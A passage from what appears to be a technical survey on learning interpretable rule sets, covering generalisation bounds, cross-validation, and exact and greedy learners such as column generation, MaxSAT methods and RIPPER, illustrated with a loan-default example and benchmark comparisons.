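Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, learn rule sets this way and count it as an advantage that there is no λ to tune. Their code specifies the number of rules, then each rule's number of conditions, features, comparison directions and thresholds. But somebody has to choose the code, and this replaces the choice of λ, since every code corresponds to a prior. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the example of a code that numbers all possible functions, so that "function 23" is simple and "function 4341134" is complicated only because of where they appear in the list.

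A code length also doesn't account for how long people take to read the rules. Yang and van Leeuwen show that, with two classes, their penalty for each rule's class probabilities grows as half the logarithm of the number of examples. It rises from about 4 bits at 200 examples to 9 at 200,000, while the number of bits a useful rule saves grows a thousandfold. More data will therefore justify more rules, even though people can't read them any faster.

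### Why short rule sets hold up on new data

There is also a statistical reason to prefer sparse rule sets, separate from the evidence on how size affects readers. A learner that chooses among many rule sets can find one that fits the training data by luck. This is less likely when it is limited to short rule sets, because there are far fewer of them than long ones.

We can count the rule sets of complexity up to C by writing each one as a string of symbols. With d binary features there are 2d possible conditions, and one more symbol marks the end of a rule. Each rule takes one symbol per condition plus one end mark, so the length of the string equals the complexity of the rule set. We can pad shorter strings to length C with extra end marks, so there are at most (2d+1)^C of these rule sets.

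For any one rule set chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading sample. The probability that the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of training examples. The probability that this happens to at least one of the (2d+1)^C sets is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, (2d+1)^C × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

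ε = √((C ln(2d+1) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule set within the budget, including the one the learner picks, has a true error rate at most ε above its training error rate. Replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) bounds the difference in both directions.

For 100 features, complexity 10, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 5.3 percentage points in either version. Raising the complexity to 40 increases this bound to 10.4 points. Adding features has a much smaller effect, since going from 100 to 10,000 increases the bound only to 7.1 points. For the two-rule loan set, with n = 200, the gap could be 19 points, so a training error of 14% guarantees only that the true error is below about 33%. Bounds of this kind are usually loose, and are more useful for seeing which factors matter than for predicting accuracy.

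The gap grows with √n when counted in errors instead of percentages, and so does the penalty that Pammer and colleagues use. But they also divide it by √m, which conflicts with the bound because it lowers the penalty for each condition when there are more features to choose from.

The guarantee assumes the training examples are an independent sample of the cases to come, so it would not have prevented the asthma rule. It also assumes nobody used the training data to choose the features. Strictly speaking, even decile thresholds violate this, but choosing features by looking at the outcomes is a much bigger problem, because the count then leaves out the features the procedure tried and rejected.

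### Choosing λ by cross-validation

In practice, most people choose λ or C by testing several values on held-out data:

1. Split the data into ten parts.
2. For each λ, learn a rule set from nine parts and count its errors on the tenth. Do this ten times, so that each part serves as the test once.
3. Take the λ with the fewest errors in total and use it to learn a rule set from all the data.

The winning error count is slightly too low because it is the lowest of several. Lawless and colleagues therefore use nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole procedure inside ten outer splits and measures accuracy on cases that were not used to choose the penalty.

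In the second step, nine-tenths of the loans contain about nine-tenths of the errors, so the switch at λ = 4 moves to about 3.6. With λ = 3.8, we would then test L∧D on the held-out parts but get the two-rule set at the end. Dividing the errors by the number of examples avoids this mismatch.

If λ is too high, the rule set is very short, or even empty, and makes many errors at similar rates on the training and held-out data. But an empty set doesn't prove that λ is too high. In the comparison by Lawless and colleagues, two rival methods ended with no rules on two datasets. On ILPD, a set of liver-patient records, the empty set's 71.5% accuracy was the highest of any method, above a random forest's 69.8%. On blood-donation records, the empty set scored 76.2%, but rule sets with an average complexity of 5.6 scored 77.9%, so the rivals had missed useful rules. An empty set never flags anyone,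 so its accuracy is high when positives are rare. A lender who loses more from a missed defaulter than from a false alarm can weight the two kinds of error differently, as Dash and colleagues suggest for unequal classes.

If λ is too low, training errors keep falling while held-out errors level off or rise. Many rules cover only a handful of cases, and different parts of the data produce different rules. The last sign is weak by itself, since Lawless and colleagues find that their rule sets can change after small changes to the data anyway.

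Cross-validation for accuracy will also select a long rule set for a tiny gain. On Adult, the method of Lawless and colleagues, tuned this way, reached 83.5% accuracy with an average complexity of 88, while a rival reached 83.0% with a complexity of 15. On credit data from FICO, their method reached 71.7% with an average complexity of 13, while RIPPER reached 71.8% with 88. One of their rule sets for these data, with two rules of three conditions each, won FICO's 2018 challenge for interpretable models. A common remedy is to take the simplest rule set whose held-out error is within one standard error of the lowest. With 200 applicants and an error rate of 14%, the standard error is about 2.5 points. If the training error rates held up on new data, L∧D, at 20%, would not qualify, and the lender should keep both rules.

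If every λ gives a rule set that is either too long or too crude, the problem is usually the features. Kusters, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features*, generated data in which the class depends on whether one number is larger than another. RIPPER can only compare each number with fixed thresholds, so it needed nine rules to approximate the sloping boundary. With a feature for the ratio of the two numbers, one rule with two conditions was enough.

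## Finding the best rule set by exact optimisation

The choice of features, loss and penalty or budget gives every possible rule set a score. An exact method looks for the rule set with the best score and proves that no other scores better. Trying every rule set works only for tiny problems. In the loan example, each of L, D and N can appear in a rule as it is, appear negated or be absent, which gives 3³ − 1 = 26 possible rules. Any selection of these rules is a rule set, so there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, rule sets. With all 14 of the lender's features (28 counting negations), there are almost 4.8 million possible rules, and the number of rule sets has more than a million digits.

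### Why no shortcut always works

A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard, since fast methods exist for some problems with just as many. But learning the smallest rule set contains an older problem, set cover, which is NP-hard. Suppose a city wants to build as few fire stations as possible, with every district in reach of at least one. We can turn this into a rule-learning problem:

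- Each district is a positive example.
- Each possible site is a binary feature, such as "in reach of site 7".
- One negative example has "no" for every feature.

A rule that does not fire on the negative example must contain at least one feature that isn't negated, so it covers at most the districts within reach of that feature's site. The smallest number of rules that fits these data is therefore the smallest number of stations needed to reach every district. A program that always found the smallest rule set quickly would also solve set cover quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

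This applies to the worst case. Real data are often easier, and the methods below differ mainly in how they take advantage of that.

### Column generation

Dash and colleagues start from an integer program, called the master program, that has a variable for every possible rule. The variable is 1 if the rule is in the set and 0 otherwise. The program minimises the Hamming loss, requiring that every positive example either satisfy a chosen rule or count as missed, and that the total complexity not exceed the budget C. Each rule is a column in the program's table of coefficients. The full program is far too large to write down, so column generation creates columns only as needed.

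It relies on a linear relaxation, which is the same program but with fractions of a rule allowed. Linear programs are much easier to solve than integer programs, and solving one also gives a dual value for each constraint. The dual value μ of a positive example, between 0 and 1, is roughly how much the loss would fall if the example no longer needed covering. The dual value λ of the budget is how much the loss would fall per extra unit of complexity allowed. This λ works like the complexity penalty, except that the solver calculates it from the budget.

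The method then repeats these steps:

1. Solve the relaxed master program using only the rules generated so far (at the start, there may be none).
2. Use the prices to search all possible rules for the one with the lowest reduced cost, which is its false alarms − the total price of the positives it covers + λ × its complexity. This search is called the pricing problem.
3. If the reduced cost is negative, the rule may improve the solution, so add it and return to step 1.
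4. If no rule has a negative reduced cost, stop. The solution is now optimal for the relaxed program with all possible rules, including those that the method never generated.

Finally, the solver returns to whole rules and picks the best selection of those generated.

For the loans, take a budget of C = 6 and start with no rules. All 80 defaulters count as missed, each has a price of 1, and λ is 0 because the budget is unused. L∧D covers 45 defaulters and has five false alarms, so its reduced cost is 5 − 45 = −40, the lowest of all 26 rules. With L∧D added, the loss falls from 80 to 40. The 35 defaulters it misses still have a price of 1. The 45 it covers now have a total price of only 5, which we can divide equally, giving each a price of 1/9. The next pricing step gives:

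| Rule | False alarms | Price of defaulters covered | Reduced cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| D∧N | 6 | 18 | −12 |
| D∧¬L∧N | 4 | 16 | −12 |
| L∧D | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| L∧N | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| N | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| D | 34 | 26 | 8 |

D covers 66 defaulters, more than any other rule here, but 45 of them now have low dual values because L∧D already covers them. D∧N covers 34, of whom 16 still have the full dual value. D∧N and D∧¬L∧N tie for the lowest reduced cost, and no other rule has a negative one. Dash and colleagues add every improving rule that the solver finds, so we add both.

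The relaxed program now selects L∧D and D∧N, which have a Hamming loss of 30 and use the full budget. One valid value of λ is 3. With this and the matching dual values, none of the 26 rules has a negative reduced cost (D∧¬L∧N is close, at +1), so the method stops. Since the solution contains no fractions, it is also optimal for the original program, so no rule set of complexity 6 or less has a lower Hamming loss on these applicants.

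The method can get stuck if the master program also limits each rule to one use. After adding L∧D, the solver can leave all 80 dual values at 1, so the pricing problem returns L∧D again, still at −40. Lawless and colleagues saw this cycling in early experiments and stopped it by dropping the limit from the relaxed program.

### The lower bound

The relaxed program allows every solution the original does, so its lowest loss can't be higher than the original's. With a budget of 5, the relaxed solution for the loans uses all of L∧D and two-thirds of D∧N, for a loss of 33.3. Losses are whole numbers, so no rule set within that budget can have a loss below 34. The best is L∧D alone, with a loss of 40. Closing this gap requires branch-and-price, which splits the problem into cases and runs column generation again within each. Dash and colleagues consider this too slow in practice and leave it out.

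The method gives a lower bound on the loss even if it stops early. Every rule has a complexity of at least 2, so at most C/2 more rules fit in the budget, and each can reduce the loss by at most the size of the lowest reduced cost. If we had stopped after the table above, the bound would have been 40 − 3 × 12 = 4, which is correct but nearly useless because the true optimum is 30.

The difficulty now lies in the pricing problem, which Lawless and colleagues prove is NP-hard too. Their proof uses the vertex cover problem, which is to find the fewest points in a network that touch every link. They make each point a feature and each link a negative example that lacks only the features at its two ends. A rule avoids matching that example only if it requires at least one of those two features, so the shortest rule with no false alarms gives the smallest vertex cover.

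For datasets with more than a couple of thousand examples, the solver has a time limit. If it finds nothing in time, a fast heuristic builds rules of up to five conditions, one condition at a time. The heuristic can discard many rules early, because adding a condition to a rule never makes it cover more positives and always increases its complexity. If λ × complexity exceeds the total dual value of the positives covered, no extension of that rule can have a negative reduced cost. For the largest datasets, the pricing problem uses a random sample of about 2,000 examples and only some of the features.

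With these measures, the method no longer guarantees an optimal rule set. Lawless and colleagues could prove that their rule set for the blood-donation records was within 0.7% of the optimum at a budget of 15, but they say they cannot compute a strong bound for medium and large datasets. On a dataset like Adult, column generation is therefore a heuristic, although it uses exact optimisation tools.

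### The 2018 comparison and the fairness extension

Dash and colleagues compared column generation with three other methods that trade accuracy for simplicity, using 15 public datasets and a five-minute limit per run. One was the Bayesian method of Wang and colleagues. The other two fix the number of rules and alternate between improving different parts of them. Column generation had the best trade-off at every level of complexity on seven datasets, and no other method did so on more than two. It was weaker on the two datasets with the most features, and sometimes at the lowest complexities.

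They also tuned each method for accuracy and included RIPPER, a greedy rule learner from 1995.

| Dataset | Column generation: accuracy | Complexity | RIPPER: accuracy | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100.0% | 32 | 98.2% | 33 |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 74.1% | 5 | 73.4% | 17 |
| Bank marketing | 90.0% | 10 | 89.9% | 56 |
| Telescope data | 85.3% | 93 | 84.5% | 177 |
| Gas sensors | 98.0% | 124 | 99.0% | 145 |

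Column generation found the perfect rule set for tic-tac-toe, which has one three-condition rule for each of the eight winning lines. Over all 15 datasets, column generation and RIPPER each had the higher accuracy about equally often. RIPPER does not prove that its rule sets are optimal, so a better search seems to improve accuracy on new cases very little. It did more to shorten the rule sets, especially on some of the larger datasets.

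An integer program also lets users add requirements. Lawless and colleagues add limits on how differently a rule set may treat two groups. Equality of opportunity limits the difference between the groups in the share of positives that the rule set misses. Equalised odds also limits the difference in false alarms, though the program counts these as Hamming loss does, once per rule that fires. Lawless and colleagues prove that this substitute for the true count can permit arbitrarily unfair rule sets, but in their tests it kept the true difference within the limit on the training data.

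The fairness limits also create a loophole. In the ordinary program, counting a positive as missed when a rule covers it never improves the solution. With a fairness limit, this miscounting could make the two groups appear equal when they are not, so an extra constraint prevents it.

One of their examples uses compas, a set of records on 5,278 US defendants, to predict who will reoffend. Without fairness limits, the rule set had 67.2% test accuracy, and the two racial groups differed by 20 percentage points in missed reoffenders and 22 points in false alarms. With a limit of five points on each, accuracy was 65.1% and the differences were 1 and 3.4 points. The fair rule set is:

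- If the defendant is not Black, has a positive risk score and is under 45, predict a repeat offence.
- If the defendant is Black, male and under 45, has a positive risk score and is charged with a misdemeanour, predict a repeat offence.

A reader can see at once that the conditions depend on race, and might well object to that. It is also clear that this set never flags a Black woman, so it misses every Black woman who reoffends. Lawless and colleagues point this out and suggest separate limits for each combination of race and sex. (They write the same about the unconstrained rule set, but its first rule, as printed, has no condition on race or sex.)

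Column generation is still used for other rule-based models. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2025 method that builds an additive ensemble, in which many rules each add to a score. The method's pricing problem is also NP-hard, and it uses decision trees to find new rules quickly. The ensemble is harder to read than a DNF rule set because no single rule determines a prediction.

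### An integer program with a fixed number of rules

The learner of Pammer and colleagues fills a fixed number of rule slots, set by the user, rather than generating rules one at a time. For each slot and each possible condition, a binary weight records whether the slot includes that condition. With two slots and six possible conditions (L, D, N and their negations), there are 12 weights, which fully determine the rule set. The program minimises the number of misclassified examples plus a penalty for each condition included, so it doesn't need Hamming loss.

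The direct formulation has a binary variable for each applicant and slot, which records whether that slot's rule fires for that applicant, and two more per applicant for the prediction and the error. Including the 12 weights, it has 812 binary variables for the 200 loans. In the improved formulation, only the 12 weights are binary, and the other 360 variables are continuous.

Most of the saving comes from the applicants who repaid. A repaid applicant is classified correctly if every rule fails, and a rule fails if it includes at least one condition that the applicant doesn't meet. An integer program requires all its constraints to hold at once, so "every rule fails" needs just one constraint per slot:

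error ≥ 1 − (number of conditions in the slot that the applicant does not meet).

For example, an applicant who repaid might have a late payment, a large debt and no new account. The slot with D∧N includes one unmet condition, N, so its constraint is error ≥ 0, which has no effect. The slot with L∧D has no unmet conditions, so its constraint is error ≥ 1. The error is therefore 1, and the formulation doesn't need a variable to indicate which rule fired.

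This doesn't work for defaulters. A defaulter is classified correctly if at least one rule fires, and a list of constraints that must all hold can't express "at least one". The program therefore still needs a variable for each defaulter and slot. These variables can be continuous, because the weights force a variable to 0 when the rule in its slot doesn't fire, and the objective pushes it to 1 otherwise.

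Pammer and colleagues also tried merging the constraints into one for each positive example and slot. This weakens the relaxation in theory but makes the program smaller. On 20 artificial datasets with a two-minute limit, average test accuracy was 90.6% for the direct version, 94.5% for the improved version and 97.7% with merged constraints. With six minutes, all three were above 98%.

The number of slots is fixed, so some may be spare. A spare slot can't be left empty, because a rule with no conditions would fire on everybody. According to Pammer and colleagues, it ends up with a copy of the shortest rule, which the user can delete afterwards. But the penalty still counts the copy's conditions, so the score depends slightly on how many slots the user chose.

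The merged version was the most accurate method, or tied for first, on each of nine datasets from the UCI repository, a standard collection. Its mean accuracy was 98.97%, compared with 97.54% for a SAT-based learner from 2025, 97.31% for the decision tree learner CART and 94.33% for RIPPER. Much of RIPPER's deficit comes from one artificial dataset, monk-2, where it scored 73.5% and the merged version scored 100%. Without monk-2, the gap in mean accuracy between the two falls from 4.6 points to 1.9. Several of the other datasets, such as tic-tac-toe, also have classes that follow exact logical rules, which suits a method that looks for a perfect fit.

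The much larger Adult dataset is a harder test. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Time limit | From scratch | Starting from RIPPER's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 76.07 | 84.75 |
| 30 minutes | 76.63 | 84.87 |
| 1 hour | 78.63 | 84.96 |
| 2 hours | 80.28 | 85.17 |

About 76.07% of the people in the Adult dataset belong to the negative class, so after five minutes the solver had found nothing better than classifying everyone as negative. The solver works far better when it starts from RIPPER's solution, which it then improves.

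Part of the difficulty is symmetry, because the slots are interchangeable. With 20 slots, the same 20 rules can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and the solver may waste time on many of them. Pammer and colleagues reduce this symmetry by removing a share of the weights that RIPPER's solution doesn't use. Removing 70% of them gave 85.52% after two hours, more than a point above RIPPER, though some of that gain may be luck because this was the best of several shares they tried. Solving the reduced program also can't prove anything about rule sets that need the removed weights.

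They report the accuracy of the rule sets but not their size, and they did not test the rule sets with readers. Size is a concern on Adult, where RIPPER's rule sets had an average complexity of 133 in the tests by Dash and colleagues. A program that starts from RIPPER's rules may well end with a long rule set.

### SAT and MaxSAT learners

A SAT solver takes a logical formula over yes/no variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. SAT solvers have become very fast on many practical problems, which is a good reason to express rule learning as a formula.

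Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, look for the smallest rule set that fits the training data perfectly. They represent a rule set as a row of N cells, each containing either a condition or a class label that ends a rule, so N is the size of the rule set. A SAT formula requires that every training example satisfies at least one rule and that every rule it satisfies predicts its class. The solver tries N = 1, then 2, and so on. The first N that works is the minimum, because the solver has already proved that all smaller values are impossible. Doubling or halving N would take fewer attempts, but solving time can grow exponentially with N, so the solver might never finish if one guess is too high.

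A perfect fit is possible only if no two examples have the same features but different classes. Every row of the table contains loans with the same features but different classes. The usual fix is to assign the majority class to every loan in a row, which introduces 28 errors before the search begins. The search for rules that predict default then finds no solution for N = 1 to 5, but at N = 6 it finds the rules L∧D and D∧N.

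Yu and colleagues also learn rules for the negative class, so that each prediction has a rule to explain it. For the loans, these would be "no large debt" and "no late payment and no new account", which together have complexity 5. The solver can handle the two classes separately, which is easier than a single search up to complexity 11.

Earlier SAT learners minimised the number of rules, then the number of conditions. Yu and colleagues object that three rules with 100 conditions each are probably harder to understand than five rules with 20 each. Their measure gives smaller rule sets but is harder to optimise when the rules must fit the training data perfectly.

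The main obstacle is the size of the formula, which grows with N × the number of examples × the number of features. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues, 2021) avoids the factor N by first finding individual rules and then choosing among them. This adapts a 1950s method for simplifying logic circuits.

The first stage uses MaxSAT, in which the solver must satisfy every hard clause and satisfies the soft clauses as far as possible. The hard clauses require a rule to cover at least one positive example and no negative ones. The soft clauses favour leaving out each condition. The solver lists every rule that meets the hard clauses but would violate them if any condition were removed. The second stage solves a set cover problem to find the smallest selection of these rules that covers every positive example.

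For the repaired loan data, the first stage finds two rules for default, L∧D and D∧N, and the second stage needs both. With many features, the first stage's list of rules can become exponentially long. But searching for one rule at a time is much simpler than searching for a whole rule set, and Ignatiev and colleagues report that their approach outperforms earlier SAT-based learners.

A perfect fit is a poor goal on noisy data, so MaxSAT can allow errors by making the correct classification of each example a weighted soft clause. Yu and colleagues use this approach to minimise errors plus a penalty for each unit of complexity. Ignatiev and colleagues report that the resulting rule sets were much easier to compute but less accurate on new data than those that fit the training data perfectly. The lower accuracy is surprising given the statistical case for short rule sets, but the penalties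 may just have been too high.

*IMLI* (Ghosh and Meel, 2020) applies MaxSAT to larger datasets by processing the data in parts. It learns a rule set from the first part. For each later part, it solves a new problem with soft clauses that favour keeping the conditions chosen so far and leaving out the rest. Ghosh and Meel found that solving time grows faster than the square of the formula's size, so solving several small problems is much faster than solving one large one.

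The new program solves a series of small problems, while MLIC, an earlier learner, solves one large one. On 351 radar readings, MLIC took an average of 917 seconds to train and the new program took half a second. MLIC reached the 1,000-second limit on six of the nine datasets, while the new program needed at most about a minute, even with 50,000 examples. However, its average accuracy in cross-validation was about three percentage points lower than MLIC's. On records of credit-card clients, its accuracy was 75.8%, which is lower than the roughly 78% achieved by predicting that nobody defaults. Each step solves its small problem exactly, but this doesn't guarantee that the final rules are the best ones for the whole dataset.

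Both of these MaxSAT learners include the trade-off between accuracy and size in their objective. Pammer and colleagues argue that SAT solvers do not naturally handle this trade-off, which is true of plain SAT but not of these two learners.

### What a certificate of optimality covers

For the loans, the certificate from column generation proves that no rule set over L, D and N with complexity at most 6 has a Hamming loss below 30 on these 200 applicants. If the lender finds the result too inaccurate, a longer search won't help, and the lender will need different features, a larger complexity budget or another loss. A heuristic search gives no such guarantee.

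But the proof of optimality applies only to the training data, and an optimal rule can still be wrong about the world. The asthma rule fitted the hospital records, so an exact learner might well have chosen it and certified the result as optimal.

A certificate also doesn't mean that the rules would stay the same with slightly different data. Lawless and colleagues trained on two different splits of the compas data with the same budget and got these rule sets, which have no rule in common:

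| | Predict a repeat offence if the risk score is positive and the defendant is |
|---|---|
| First split | at most 45; or a man over 45 with at least four prior offences and no misdemeanour charge |
| Second split | a woman; or a man between 25 and 45 with at least ten prior offences |

The two rule sets performed about equally well. But only the first flags a 30-year-old man with a positive risk score and no prior offences, and only the second flags a 60-year-old woman with a positive score. Proving that each set was optimal for its own split would not help a court choose between them.

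Low complexity does not guarantee that people can read the rules either. Ghosh and Meel's program learned a single rule for Adult with 28 conditions, far fewer than RIPPER's 108. Of the 28 conditions, 27 are negated, and 11 only exclude countries of origin, such as Cambodia and Vietnam. It is hard to see what a reader would learn about income from this rule, though Ghosh and Meel describe their rules as very intuitive.

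Two rule sets of equal complexity can also differ in how long their explanations are. Four rules with two conditions each and three rules with three conditions each both have complexity 12. With the four short rules, two conditions always explain a positive prediction, but a negative one may need four, one unmet condition from each rule. With the three longer rules, either kind of prediction needs at most three. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) studies which rule sets guarantee that any prediction, positive or negative, can be explained with at most k features. A learner that minimises only errors and complexity doesn't account for explanation length, so its certificate of optimality doesn't cover it.

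## Finding rules by faster, approximate search

Exact solvers slow down badly on large datasets such as Adult, so most rule learners don't prove that their rule set is optimal. Some build the set greedily, one rule at a time, and others choose from a shortlist of candidate rules. Neural networks can learn soft versions of rules, which a program then rounds to logical rules. Most recently, some methods use language models to write the rules.

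### Sequential covering

Sequential covering learns one rule, removes the examples that the rule covers, and learns the next rule from the rest. Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, introduced the best-known version, RIPPER, by improving an earlier algorithm called IREP. The main loop is:

1. Split the remaining examples at random, with two-thirds for growing a rule and one-third for pruning it.
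2. Start with an empty rule and keep adding the condition with the highest information gain, until the rule covers no negative examples in the growing set.
3. Delete conditions from the end of the rule if this raises its score on the pruning set. RIPPER's score is (p − n)/(p + n), where p and n are the numbers of positives and negatives that the rule covers there.
4. Add the rule to the set, remove every example it covers, and return to step 1.

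The information gain from adding a condition to a rule is the number of positives the longer rule covers, times the increase in the base-2 logarithm of the rule's precision. A condition therefore scores well if it makes the rule more precise without losing many positives.

For the loans, suppose that every random split has the same proportions as the full table, so that we can use the full counts. D has the highest gain at the start, and L has the highest gain after D. Adding N or its negation to L∧D leaves the precision at 90%, so the rule stops growing. Its pruning score is 0.8, compared with 0.32 for D alone, so both conditions stay. The method then removes the 50 applicants whom L∧D covers and starts again with the other 150. The gains at the start of each round are:

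| First condition | All 200 applicants | 150 left after L∧D | 130 left after D∧N |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 47.7 | 17.8 | 0.9 |
| L | 33.6 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| N | 20.6 | 20.1 | 2.7 |

In the second round, N has the highest gain, although it had the lowest of the three at the start. The first round removed most of the defaulters with a large debt, so D is now much less useful. The method picks N, then D, which gives the rule D∧N. In the third round it grows L∧N, which covers four defaulters and six people who repaid. IREP stops when a rule is wrong more than half the time on the pruning data, so it rejects L∧N and returns L∧D and D∧N, the best set for these features.

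Among all 200 applicants, L∧N is right for 22 of the 30 it flags, or 73%. The method rejects it because earlier rules already flag 18 of those 22 defaulters. This is the right decision for a DNF rule set, since flagging the same person twice achieves nothing. But the method therefore fits each late rule only to the cases that earlier rules left over. If someone deletes an early rule, the later rules were never fitted to the cases that rule covered. The method also never checks whether an early rule was a good start, which can make the set longer than necessary. Tic-tac-toe needs eight rules, but RIPPER used an average of 9.5 in the tests in *Learning Interpretable Decision Rule Sets* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022).

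Two of Cohen's changes to IREP fixed problems with its pruning score and its stopping rule. The pruning score ranked a rule that covers 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives above one that covers 1,000 positives and a single negative. The stopping rule could end the search too early because of one bad error estimate. This is a risk when a concept needs many small rules, since the estimate for each is noisy. On noise-free data from the formula (a∧b) ∨ (a∧c) ∨ (a∧d∧e), IREP's error stayed at 9.5% whether it had 100 examples or 100,000.

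RIPPER keeps adding rules until the total description length is more than 64 bits above the shortest so far, and then deletes rules that made the description longer. In the loan example, adding L∧N would increase the bits needed to record the outcomes from 117 to 121, not counting the bits for the rule itself, so RIPPER would delete it. A last pass revises the finished rules, which partly compensates for having added them greedily.

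The main advantage is speed. Cohen found that IREP could process 500,000 artificial examples in about seven minutes on a 1990s machine, while he estimated that C4.5rules, a leading rule learner of the time, would need 79 years. RIPPER also scales almost linearly, and its error was no higher than that of C4.5rules on 22 of 37 problems.

Rules can also start long and become shorter. *Bayes Point Rule Set Learning* (Aiolli, Bergamin and colleagues, 2022) first turns all the feature values of one positive example into a rule. It then drops conditions so that the rule covers more positives without covering any negatives. If no existing rule can be shortened to cover a positive example in this way, that example starts a new rule.

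The result depends on the order of the examples. If we give every loan in a row that row's majority class, one order produces L∧D and D∧¬L∧N, and another produces D∧N and L∧D∧¬N. No order produces the shorter pair L∧D and D∧N, because each rule keeps every condition that its examples share. Aiolli and colleagues therefore run the method many times and pool the rules. They classify a case as positive if the number of rules it satisfies exceeds half the number of runs. Pooling improved accuracy, but the pooled rules are no longer a DNF rule set, since satisfying one rule may not be enough for a positive prediction.

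### Mining candidates and choosing among them

Another approach is to list promising rules first and then choose a few. Frequent-pattern mining lists every conjunction that covers at least a minimum number of examples, known as the support threshold. Adding a condition never increases coverage, so if L∧N falls below the threshold, the miner can skip every longer rule that contains it.

With a threshold of 50 applicants, 13 of the 26 possible loan rules remain. L∧D barely qualifies, but D∧N covers only 40 applicants and drops out. Without D∧N, the best set any selection method can build is L∧D alone, which makes 40 errors instead of 28.

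Support thresholds are especially risky when positives are rare. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a rule that catches half of the fraud with no false positives covers only 0.5% of payments, so even a 1% threshold excludes it. Measuring support among the positives alone avoids this problem. Lowering the threshold also helps, but the list of candidate rules can then grow to millions. Many methods instead take their candidates from the branches of an ensemble of decision trees. This gives a shorter list, but it is unclear which rules are missing.

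Coverage often has diminishing returns that the selection step can use. D∧N adds 40 applicants to an empty set, but only 20 to a set that already contains L∧D. A function with this property is called submodular, and the property gives a lower bound on how well greedy selection does. Suppose the best K rules cover M examples. At any point, adding at least one of those K rules would close at least 1/K of the greedy set's shortfall from M. Greedy selection picks the rule that adds the most, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/K of the shortfall. After K steps, at most (1 − 1/K)^K of it remains, which is always below 37%, so the greedy set covers at least 63% of M.

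An accurate rule set must also avoid false alarms. Yang and colleagues maximise a profit, defined as the number of positives covered minus each rule's false alarms and a penalty λ for each condition, and they also penalise overlap. This profit is the Hamming loss in another form. Adding a rule can reduce the profit, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply directly.

One greedy method gives less credit for positives in the early steps, which discourages a broad but inaccurate first rule. For the loans, with two rules allowed and λ = 3, the first step counts each defaulter as half. L∧D scores 22.5 − 5 − 6 = 11.5, while D scores −4. The second step counts new defaulters in full, and D∧N has the highest score, 16 − 6 − 6 = 4.

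The final profit is 61 − 11 − 12 = 38, the best possible. The theorem for this method guarantees a profit of only 15.6 here, which is 63% of the positives that the best set covers, minus all of that set's costs.

Even this guarantee requires every step to find the best rule among all possible ones, which is impractical with thousands of features. Yang and colleagues instead use a local search that adds, removes and swaps conditions, and they acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer holds. On five of the nine datasets where they could also solve each step exactly, the local search gave the same rule sets as the exact method. If the candidate rules come from a fixed list, the guarantee holds again, but only relative to the best rule set that can be built from that list.

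The table compares their method with RIPPER and with a fast version of column generation that replaces the exact pricing step with a heuristic.

| Dataset | Submodular selection | RIPPER | Fast column generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.4%, 9 rules, 83 conditions | 83.3%, 43 rules, 337 conditions | 82.8%, 2 rules, 6 conditions |
| Bank marketing | 84.4%, 18 rules, 119 conditions | 82.9%, 44 rules, 269 conditions | 82.3%, 11 rules, 19 conditions |
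| Telescope data | 84.6%, 19 rules, 136 conditions | 82.2%, 52 rules, 391 conditions | 80.8%, 3 rules, 6 conditions |
| Gas sensors | 98.2%, 13 rules, 74 conditions | 99.0%, 24 rules, 107 conditions | 95.9%, 4 rules, 15 conditions |

Submodular selection clearly improves on RIPPER for the first three datasets. Its advantage over column generation is harder to judge. On Adult, it scores 1.6 points higher but uses over 14 times as many conditions, and many readers would prefer column generation's two short rules. Yang and colleagues also tried only three penalty strengths for column generation. In Dash and colleagues' tests, column generation reached 85.3% on the telescope data with longer rules.

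Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, give coverage priority over accuracy. They take between 160 and about 1,500 candidate rules from boosted trees and keep those that are short and accurate enough. They then choose up to a dozen that together cover as many examples as possible, with limits or penalties on overlap. One of their two algorithms repeatedly takes the rule with the highest coverage and discards the candidates that overlap it too much. The other trades coverage against average overlap and is faster on long lists. Averages over 12 datasets were:

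| Method | Coverage | Accuracy | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap limit | 97% | 85% | 7 |
| Overlap penalty | 91% | 84% | 7 |
| Interpretable decision sets | 35% | 82% | 8 |
| RIPPER | 31% | 80% | 7 |

Coverage figures should be compared with care because RIPPER's rules here describe only the positive class, while the new methods also have rules for the negative class. A DNF rule set that covered everyone would flag everyone, and the best loan rule set covers 35% of applicants. Low coverage is a more serious criticism of Lakkaraju and colleagues' decision sets, which have rules for several classes. At 35% coverage, about two-thirds of cases get the default class, and the people concerned are given no rule that explains the decision.

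The accuracy comparison is also questionable. Antony and colleagues limited RIPPER to ten rules, and it reached only 66% on the telescope data, where Yang and colleagues measured 82.2%.

The theory has a problem too. Antony and colleagues state that the version with an overlap penalty achieves at least a quarter of the best possible score, but their proof requires the score to be submodular, and it isn't. If three rules cover the same 60 people, adding the second raises the average overlap, as they define it, by 30, and adding the third raises it by only 10. Submodularity would require the third rule to lower the score by at least as much as the second. The method may still work well, as the coverage figures suggest, but this guarantee doesn't follow.

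### Networks that learn soft rules

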